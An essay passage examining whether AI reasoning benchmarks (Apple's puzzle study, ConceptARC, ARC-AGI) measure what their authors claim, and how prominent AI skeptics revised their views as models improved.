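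### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, six Apple researchers, four of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of what happens when puzzles get larger. They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles: block stacking, river crossing, checkers jumping and the Tower of Hanoi. They also compared some of these models with versions that answer without long reasoning.

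In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the others onto it. The smallest number of moves, T(*n*), is therefore 2T(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, this gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

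| Disks | Minimum moves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models, or nearly so, and sometimes better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on the hardest ones both kinds scored close to zero. With the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks but almost always failed at eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts at eight disks and failed at nine.

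The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit and suggested that current methods might face barriers to general reasoning.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics replied that some models had failed because they reached the token limit. This is certainly true of very large towers. A tower of 15 disks requires 32,767 moves, and the format required three numbers for every move, but the limit of 64,000 tokens left fewer than two tokens per move. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers with more than 12 disks.

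Output limits do not explain the failures at eight disks. The model had about 250 tokens for each move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake usually came after only 40 or 50 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats a stronger form of the objection, that the tokens needed grow roughly with the square of the number of moves because the format requires the full sequence at each step. But the Apple prompt required a complete list for each possible solution a model considered, not after each move.

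A small chance of error on every move could produce an early mistake even if the models had not lost the method. Claude's results allow a rough check of this explanation. If Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, it made a mistake on about one move in 600. At that rate it would have solved about two-thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, and its first mistake with ten disks would usually have come after several hundred moves. But it nearly always failed with eight disks, and with ten its first mistake typically came within about 100 moves. Claude must have made more mistakes per move as the tower grew, so Shojaee and colleagues were right that something besides length was going wrong. The higher error rate may have been related to the shorter reasoning, since a model that stops checking its work will make more mistakes.

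The objection to the river-crossing puzzles was also correct. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, so a model that said this would have been right. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too, explaining that six pairs need a boat that holds four.

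Even with this correction, the models did poorly, because most of them already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude typically made its first mistake at about the fourth. Neither the output limit nor an impossible puzzle can explain these failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web may contain few examples of larger river crossings. If so, these failures are better evidence that the models depend on familiar material than anything in the Tower of Hanoi results.

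### Writing a program or listing the moves

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing every move themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the comment calls these tests preliminary. It also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a puzzle with fewer moves may require searching among many options.

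Shojaee and colleagues answered that models have probably seen programs for these puzzles in training, so writing one does not show that they understand it. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which a student has to integrate by hand even though software could do it. This is a fair reason to test models without tools. But if a student writes down a correct general method and then slips on line 200 of the arithmetic, the slip does not show a lack of understanding. The programs are evidence that the models knew the method, perhaps from memory, but could not carry it out reliably when they had to write the lists.

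Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate trouble finding an algorithm from trouble executing it by putting the algorithm in the prompt. This made little difference, and they concluded that models have trouble following logical steps. For the Tower of Hanoi, this fits the view that the models already knew the algorithm and had trouble executing it. To check that the result was not specific to a famous puzzle, they repeated the experiment with checkers jumping, in which red and blue pieces must swap sides, and again the algorithm did not help.

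The checkers result is less convincing than it sounds. The supplied algorithm tries each legal move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to do nearly all the searching. A better test would supply a strategy that gives the right move each time.

*LEAD* (2026) uses such a design. It gives the model the optimal strategy for both puzzles and forbids tools. The model must write down each move and the resulting position, so the researchers can distinguish a wrong choice of move from a mistake in tracking the pieces. *LEAD* also compares having the model work through the puzzle in one long response with having it make one move at a time while seeing only the current position. If a model succeeds only when making one move at a time, it can apply the strategy but has trouble keeping a long solution in order.

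Newer models can write much longer solutions than those Apple tested. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning test, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem without tools, which is longer than the full solution for ten disks. This disproves the idea that a language model cannot get through more than a thousand steps without a mistake. However, elevator plans repeat a few actions many times, and one success is not enough to estimate how often GPT-5 would manage this.

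## Did the tests measure what their authors claimed?

Most of the tests measured only part of what their authors claimed. A model can pass a test without the ability its authors had in mind, because it was trained on the answers or the format, or because it found a shortcut. It can also fail despite having the ability, as when Apple's researchers asked for more Tower of Hanoi moves than some models' output limits allowed. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has found errors of both kinds by asking models to state the rule behind each answer.

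### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what someone is able to do from what they do on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and panic can make a competent student perform badly.

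Mitchell's example of performance without competence is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell argues that AI researchers run too few control experiments like Pfungst's.

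Disguised planning problems and altered alphabets are controls of this kind, but they don't show what rule a model was following.

### Asking models for their rules

To find out, Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 grids. In 2023, GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts.

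Two years later, Claas Beger, Mitchell and their colleagues gave the 480 grids to three reasoning models for *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each model had one try per grid and had to return an answer and a rule in ordinary words. The human results came from the 2023 study, in which online workers had also described their rules.

The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended rules fit all the examples but used something else, and incorrect rules did not fit the examples.

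In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest of several colored objects. Claude Sonnet 4 and a person both gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples only because of the sizes and colors the puzzle's author happened to choose, so the researchers classed it as unintended. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, does not fit every example, so they classed it as incorrect.

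These are the results when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code:

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

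The last three columns are shares of the correct grids. For people, they leave out the 19% of correct grids whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 9% of people's. Beger and colleagues report about 7% for people because they include unclassifiable rules in the total.

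Using unintended rules also lowered o3's score. Judging by the published percentages, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. For more than half of its wrong grids, o3 stated a rule that fit every example but wasn't the one people find natural. This failure is relevant because Chollet built ARC around knowledge that people supposedly share from birth, but it differs from being unable to find a rule.

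The comparison with people is weakened by a difference in format. People saw colored pictures while the models were given numbers, and nobody has checked whether people given numbers would use similar shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are arguing only against inferring humanlike abstraction from high scores on the text version. Their results are good evidence against that inference, even if part of the difference between people and models comes from using numbers instead of pictures.

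### Can the stated rules be trusted?

A model could reach its answer in one way and describe another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it produced. In the text condition, the rule and grid matched for 98% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's, including wrong answers.

A match shows that the rule describes the answer, but the model may have reached it another way, because many rules can produce the same grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude got it by listing the least frequent color numbers in order and taking the second smallest. That rule would have matched Claude's grid just as well if Claude had looked for the middle color instead.

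The rules also varied from one run to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the grids, and the rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of them. Some of this variation may come from the sorting, since four people who independently classified 192 rules agreed on about 85% of them. The overall share of each kind of rule hardly changed between runs, so the study is a reasonable guide to how often these models state shortcuts. But a single stated rule is weak evidence of how a model will treat the same puzzle next time.

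Giving the model more test grids for the same puzzle is a stronger check, because a shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on another. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight models that anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

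That pattern would be expected if Qwen often found a rule that was only partly right, but carelessness could explain some of it. A solver that knew every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete all ten grids in only 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues give no human scores on the new puzzles, so it is unclear how far Qwen falls short of a person. They also did not test the leading commercial models.

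Mondorf and colleagues studied Qwen's internal activity, which avoids relying on what the model writes. They compared its activity after it had read the examples of different puzzles. In 73% of comparisons in one of the middle layers, the activity was more similar for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, than for two that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered the figure only to 72%, so Qwen seems to represent the operations themselves, not only how the grids look. The researchers leave open whether it uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

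### Failures that hid an ability

When Beger and colleagues showed the same puzzles as images, scores fell sharply. With Python, o3's score dropped from 75.6% to 29.2%, and without it from 77.1% to 5.6%. Neither of the other models reached 7%.

The stated rules make these failures look different:

| Model, given images and Python | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
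| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it drew the right grid. The models often got the grid size wrong, placed objects slightly off or mixed up colors. Such errors appeared in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Someone who looked only at the grids would conclude that Gemini could hardly do these puzzles. But poor vision also made the rules harder to find, since o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the grids when it had them as text.

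ARC Prize gives models text, which avoids most of these visual errors but lets models use the numbers that stand for colors as clues. To test how much this matters, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public ARC puzzles with a punctuation mark. GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell by about 6 points in one run and 10 in another. Beger and colleagues think training on ARC puzzles had made the model too dependent on the numbers.

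That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that some of the official scores came from practice with the format. But a model may also read rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of digits, which would lower its score even if it had never practiced. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so it cannot have relied mainly on familiar numbers to solve those puzzles.

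Strict marking can hide an ability too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% on the text puzzles without Python, well below the human score. It rose to 72.5%, level with the human score, when the researchers also accepted grids with extra brackets, commas or similar departures from the requested format. Most other models' scores changed little. One ConceptARC puzzle also had a misplaced cell in an example, but excluding that puzzle raised no score by more than about half a point. The dispute over harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 was also about whether the official test hid an ability, in that case by taking away the model's memory.

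### Using a rule in other ways

Someone who has learned a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. *PotARCin*, a later study by Beger, Mitchell and Ryan Yi, tested five other uses on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model had to

- write a Python program that carries out the rule,
- tell correct examples from faulty ones,
- invent a new example,
- repair a faulty example, and
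- work backward from an output grid to a possible input.

The five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but succeeded at all five other uses for only 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles, they succeeded at all five for 1–8%.

The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because a solver that got each use right 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 59% of the time. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had previously got all five uses right. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different uses once each, and in 20.2% when given the same use five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from ordinary inconsistency, and only a few from the change of use.

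No group of ordinary people has done the five tasks. Many people who can solve an ARC puzzle could not write the program, so the low totals cannot show that the models understand the rules less well than people do. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort.

*PotARCin* reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. The researchers see this as models contradicting rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree, so choosing these cases nearly guarantees a low figure. The cases do show that the model had the right rule in one setting and failed to apply it in another. One can call that a lack of understanding, as the researchers are inclined to, or competence with unreliable performance.

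### How much a pass should change your mind

A simple calculation shows why familiar questions are such weak evidence. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a system is equally likely to be a general reasoner or a system trained narrowly for this sort of test. A general reasoner passes with probability 0.9 and a narrow system with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system that passes is a general reasoner is

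(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

The pass raises the estimate only from 50% to 60%, because a narrow system would probably have passed too. A failure would have moved it further, from 50% down to 20%. If the questions were so unlike anything in training that a narrow system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

| Test | General reasoner passes | Narrow system passes | Chance of a general reasoner after a pass | After a failure |
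|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar questions | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar questions in a format the system reads badly | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

The last row shows that when a test's format is bad, a failure that would otherwise be strong evidence against general reasoning barely changes the estimate. The image version of ConceptARC was probably such a test for Gemini.

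Keeping questions unpublished stops a model from recalling the answers, but a narrow system can still do well if it has practiced on similar questions. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on nothing but their own puzzles, so it can't do anything else. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples of each puzzle and 77.4% with 24 examples. Qwen solved 63.5% with three examples. The small network's practice puzzles followed the same rules as the test, which is more help than a company should get with a hidden ARC set.

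Comparisons between old and new questions are useful but hard to interpret. The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which had been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The models may have done better on the old puzzles because they had seen them in training, or because the new ones are harder. Some new counting puzzles, for example, require drawing colored stripes over the grid, while the old ones usually required separate bars.

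Passing several tests is not always much stronger evidence than passing one. Five independent passes on the familiar questions would raise the estimate to 88%, since each multiplies the odds by 1.5. But if the same practice puzzles explain all five, the later passes add very little to the first. The same practice may explain scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use the same kind of grid.

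The calculation also shows how reasonable people can disagree about the same result. Someone who gave a system a 10% chance of being a general reasoner should move to 50% after it passes the unfamiliar questions, while someone who started at 50% should move to 90%. Both are simplifying, because a model can reason generally about some subjects and narrowly about others.

### Judging machines by human standards

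People can usually pass a test in only a few ways, and tests designed for people depend on this. Few people could pass a medical exam by remembering thousands of similar questions, so a pass is decent evidence that a person knows medicine. Mitchell warns that such assumptions may fail for systems that memorize much better than people do, in which case a test that is valid for people will overstate a machine's ability.

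Human standards can also make machines look worse than they are. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways this happens. One is to treat every failure as a missing ability, when an unrelated demand of the test may have caused it. For example, one study found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

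Even answering a question can require a skill the test isn't meant to measure. A model may give the sentence "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but choose the wrong one when asked which is better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the prompted answers as its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about false-belief tests, where a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

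It can be too easy to excuse a model's failure by pointing to something the test required besides the ability it was meant to measure. Taylor Webb and his colleagues argued that the altered alphabets in Lewis and Mitchell's analogy test required counting letter positions, which models at that time did badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the alphabet. That could explain the gap between people and models. But nearly every failure involves some extra requirement, and if naming one were enough to excuse a failure, almost no failure would count. Lampinen's argument is convincing because he removed the extra requirement and the models then succeeded.

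The other mistake is to dismiss a method because people do not use it. Millière and Rathkopf say what matters is whether the method works generally. Two rules that Beger and colleagues classed as unintended show why this is a useful standard:

- Claude had to find the lowest shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, and chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples and would have worked on all three test grids, but it fails as soon as the lowest shape is a dense one.
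- Gemini had to remove the magenta cells outside a shape, and removed those next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. A programmer might define "outside" in much the same way. The rule would miss cells in the middle of a thick magenta block, but it works for enclosing shapes of any size.

Claude's rule is clearly a shortcut, but Gemini's is closer to another way of expressing the intended concept. Counting both as the same kind of error probably exaggerates how often the models failed to grasp it.

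A related mistake is to compare machines with people who never make mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this "anthropofabulation", a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. People got 27% of the ConceptARC grids wrong, although the puzzles were supposed to be easy for them. Anyone who treats o3's errors as proof that it cannot abstract would have to say the same about people.

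### Necessary or sufficient?

Test authors can claim that passing is necessary for an ability or that it is sufficient. If passing is necessary, anything with the ability will pass, so a failure is evidence that the ability is missing. If passing is sufficient, only something with the ability will pass, so a pass is evidence that the ability is present. In the calculation above, general reasoners almost always pass a necessary test, and narrow systems almost never pass a sufficient one.

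Levesque came close to claiming that solving his Winograd schemas would be enough to show common sense. He mistakenly assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve them because people do, but a machine might solve them in another way. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe a similar mistake in vision research in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Earlier work had suggested that some visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms, but their experiments suggest that these might not be necessary.

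In 2019, Chollet wrote that ARC "can be used to measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", in a passage that Beger and colleagues quote. But before any model did well on it, he also warned about shortcuts and about training on similar puzzles, so he offered ARC as a sufficient test only under certain conditions. OpenAI has never fully described how it trained o3, so it is hard for anyone else to tell whether the model met those conditions.

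Mitchell's group was less consistent with ConceptARC. In 2023 it took people's high scores across the variations of each concept as a sign that they had generalized successfully. By that standard, o3's slightly higher score in 2025 should also have been a sign of successful generalization, but the group then looked at the stated rules as well. This was reasonable, because the 2023 study had already collected rules from people, and 91% of those that could be classified were the intended ones. Still, the 2023 paper had compared people and programs by their grids, and it would have been better to announce that rules would count too before a model did well on the grids.

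The studies that altered or enlarged puzzles are better at showing that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A system that plans by following rules should still succeed when the blocks are renamed, so GPT-4's collapse on disguised problems was evidence that it did not plan this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on them removes that objection, but does not show that it can plan a real event such as a wedding. Bender and Koller also predicted failure in their octopus argument, but they named no particular test that would be sufficient to show understanding.

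Marcus and Brundage were the clearest about what their test would measure, because they said in advance what eight successes would show. Their list is close to a sufficient test of that but far from a necessary one, since almost no human could pass it.

Chollet later proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This was an attempt to build a sufficient test out of many necessary ones. Each new task could expose a missing ability, so the claim of AGI gets stronger the harder people search without finding a task that does. The proposal includes no criterion for when they should stop searching.

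## How did the skeptics change their views, including their views on AI risk?

Most of the best-known skeptics came to accept that newer systems could do things they had doubted, but kept the theories behind their doubts. Douglas Hofstadter's views changed much more. In 2023 he gave up a view of machine intelligence he had held for decades and became frightened of AI. The views of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, have changed much less, and he still argues that language models are too limited to threaten humanity.

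When models did well on a test, some skeptics conceded that the models had the ability being tested, some credited a change in how companies build the models, and some disputed what the test measured. Several skeptics gave more than one of these responses. Emily Bender makes a claim that no test score could refute.

### Conceding the ability

In June 2022, Hofstadter argued in The Economist that GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions showed that it did not notice how little it understood. About a year later, he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take centuries to rival human thought. Now he felt that they might soon far surpass people, perhaps in five years or twenty, though he said he had no way of knowing.

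The speed of progress surprised Hofstadter. So did the kind of system responsible, because he had never expected anything like thought from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. His change of view deserves attention because he had spent his career thinking about minds. But he based it on general impressions, which skeptics had wanted to replace with tests, and did not point to a particular test.

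Bryan Caplan conceded after GPT-4 got an A on an exam he had written. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then within two months called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". His complaint was about the agents available at the time, so better agents could resolve it without refuting any theory.

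### Crediting a new design

Chollet's theory held up better than his forecasts. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* recounts his June 2024 interview with Patel, in which he thought language models had reached a plateau but accepted that only results could show whether they would master ARC. That year he also complained about the industry's focus on language models, saying that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark a month after GPT-6 Astra's release, but he made it before o3.

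Chollet called o3 a breakthrough in December 2024, but in January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed that a system had more than zero fluid intelligence and gave little indication of how intelligent it was. He credited the progress to what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to a new problem while working on it. The Decoder reports that he contrasted this with simply making models bigger, which he thought was no longer advancing true intelligence. Late in 2025, he still wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

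This fits what Chollet had told Patel before o3, that adaptation during the test was what mattered. But he underestimated how fast models would get better at it. In August 2025, he told Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes him as predicting in February 2026 that AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about one year. According to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's biggest LLM launch of all time* (2026), Chollet said in September that this had happened about twice as fast as he expected. He took the rise in scores from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months as a sign of rapid progress in AI agents.

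Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. But with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now says leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

Subbarao Kambhampati also attributed the improvement to a change in design. In 2024, he and his colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help if a separate program checks their plans. When o1-preview did far better than earlier models on block stacking, they called it a "large reasoning model" and kept their claim about standard language models. The distinction is reasonable, because nearly all standard models had failed the disguised problems, and reasoning models learn from answers that a program has checked.

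However, the claim applies to fewer and fewer of the systems people use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved most of a harder set of disguised planning problems without an outside checker to correct it during the test. A checker may have helped during training, but needing one then is a much weaker requirement than needing one whenever the model plans.

Marcus welcomed Astra's design more warmly than anyone, because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly did so. Astra's notes included the kind of precise symbolic description he meant. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing.

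Marcus has argued that reasoning needs symbols and that developers should combine neural networks with separate symbolic parts. Astra's notes support the first claim. If Astra learned to write them through ordinary training, they count against the second, because a neural network would have developed the symbols without such parts. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra learned this way, and Marcus complains that they know so little about how it works.

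In a separate experiment, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to navigate, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. This is closer to Marcus's hybrid, because conventional software carries out the symbolic steps. But Astra's official scores did not come from this setup, so they are not evidence that it needed the hybrid to succeed.

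Doubts about scaling were common beyond this group. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 experts thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Reasoning models already existed when the survey came out in March 2025, but its wording leaves unclear whether experts counted them as a current approach. Those who did were making a much stronger claim than those who meant only bigger versions of GPT-4.

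### Disputing what the test measured

Marcus called Astra's ARC result impressive but denied that it proved AGI. He thought the key question was how robust its symbolic modeling would be, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize largely agreed. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while someone running a business, for example, often has to decide what the goal should be. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

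When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus offered a ten-point definition and thought Astra met only one or two of the points. Marcus accepted that Astra was a genuine advance, so the dispute is about what follows from the score.

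Melanie Mitchell's objections are about how models reach their answers. Her group found evidence that o3 used more shortcuts than people did on ConceptARC. Other researchers can check that evidence, which makes it a much better response than declaring that the test must have been too easy. But it comes from grid puzzles and does not show whether Astra uses similar shortcuts in ARC-AGI-3's games.

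### A claim that no score could refute

None of these results gives Bender a reason to change her position. She and Nanna Inie wrote in 2026 that even flawless performance would not make a system intelligent. Such a claim can be reasonable. For example, a pocket calculator gets every sum right, but hardly anyone concludes that it understands numbers.

In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that the imitation of understanding would eventually fail. If Bender's argument now allows flawless performance, people can no longer use it to predict what the next model will fail to do. Her conclusion has stayed the same, but it now implies much less about what AI systems will be able to do.

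### Did they move the goalposts?

People often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, or changing what counts as success after a system has succeeded. In March 2026, someone in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that once models mastered ARC-AGI-3, Chollet would say companies had gamed the test and would release ARC-AGI-4. Another user replied that Chollet had never hidden his plan to keep improving the benchmarks.

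The prediction was partly right, since Chollet has announced ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, but he treated Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 as real. He had already said when ARC-AGI-3 came out that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize also warned at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI.

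eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports one critic's argument that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low results. Chollet replied that models did well only with elaborate harnesses, and that these contained the intelligence of the people who built them. The squared penalty for extra actions lowered scores, but ARC Prize announced it in advance and later made several changes that helped the models, including an easier human baseline.

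Chollet is more open to the charge over ARC-AGI-1. In 2019, he speculated that users could teach a wide range of tasks to any system that matched people on the test. After o3 succeeded on it, he called it the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence and said that passing it meant rather little. He had always warned about shortcuts, and failing a test can be informative even if passing it is not very informative. Still, he had not presented the test so modestly when he introduced it, and he and his colleagues had taken the low scores as a sign that progress toward AGI had stalled.

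Marcus has kept some of his standards for a long time. Understanding a new film was his goal for AI in 2014 and is still one of his ten tasks. Solving ARC puzzles was never on the list. He set a higher overall standard in his bet with Miles Brundage than in his earlier offer to Elon Musk, but he wasn't responding to a model's success, and Brundage agreed to the new terms.

He was less consistent about short questions. In 2020, he used GPT-2's wrong answers as evidence that it was time to invest in other approaches. Once newer models answered the same questions correctly, he objected that public examples are a poor test because developers can train on them. That is a good reason to ignore right answers to the exact questions he published, but not right answers to new questions of the same kind, if he would have counted wrong answers to them as evidence.

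Kambhampati's group did better in this respect. It had tested models on the disguised block problems before o1 existed, then gave o1-preview the same problems and reported its much higher scores. This earlier use made it clear that the skeptics would have accepted the test if o1-preview had failed.

Believers in rapid progress can also move the goalposts. The 2025 essay *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who declared o3 AGI and wrote a day later that he did not mind if others disagreed. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which is about as hard to refute as Bender's claim. But the essay called o3's 3% conclusive evidence that o3 was not AGI. Anyone who gave that score so much weight should also have been impressed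 by GPT-6 Astra, which scored 95.0% on the same benchmark, according to Latent Space.

Skeptics have a good reply to the charge: when a model beats a test, the result can reveal a weakness in the test. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had both worked on the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that this had happened with the challenge. An author who learns that a test has such a weakness should change it.

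The reply that a test was weak is convincing only when there is evidence of the weakness besides a model having passed. On Winograd schemas, models that chose the right noun often could not identify the right explanation. Brute-force programs had already solved many of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles. If the only evidence against a test is that a language model passed it, the skeptic is assuming that language models cannot have the ability, when the test was supposed to find out whether they do.

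ARC-AGI-3 has so far held up better than the earlier tests by this standard. A small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen won its preview contest in 2025, but scored only 12.58%. To dismiss Astra's result as a trick, a skeptic would have to show how a much simpler system could get a similar score, or that Astra does badly on comparable games that developers could not have prepared it for. Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games gave some evidence of that kind about Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

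### What changed about AI risk?

LeCun is the clearest example of a skeptic who has cited AI's limits as a reason to set aside the risk of human extinction. In October 2023, he told the Financial Times that debating this risk was premature until someone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. This argument works only if AI lacks an ability it needs to become dangerous and people will have enough warning before it gains that ability.

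In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text because no text explains it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. This showed that text contains more information about everyday objects than he had thought, though it did not show that the models understood physics as a cat does.

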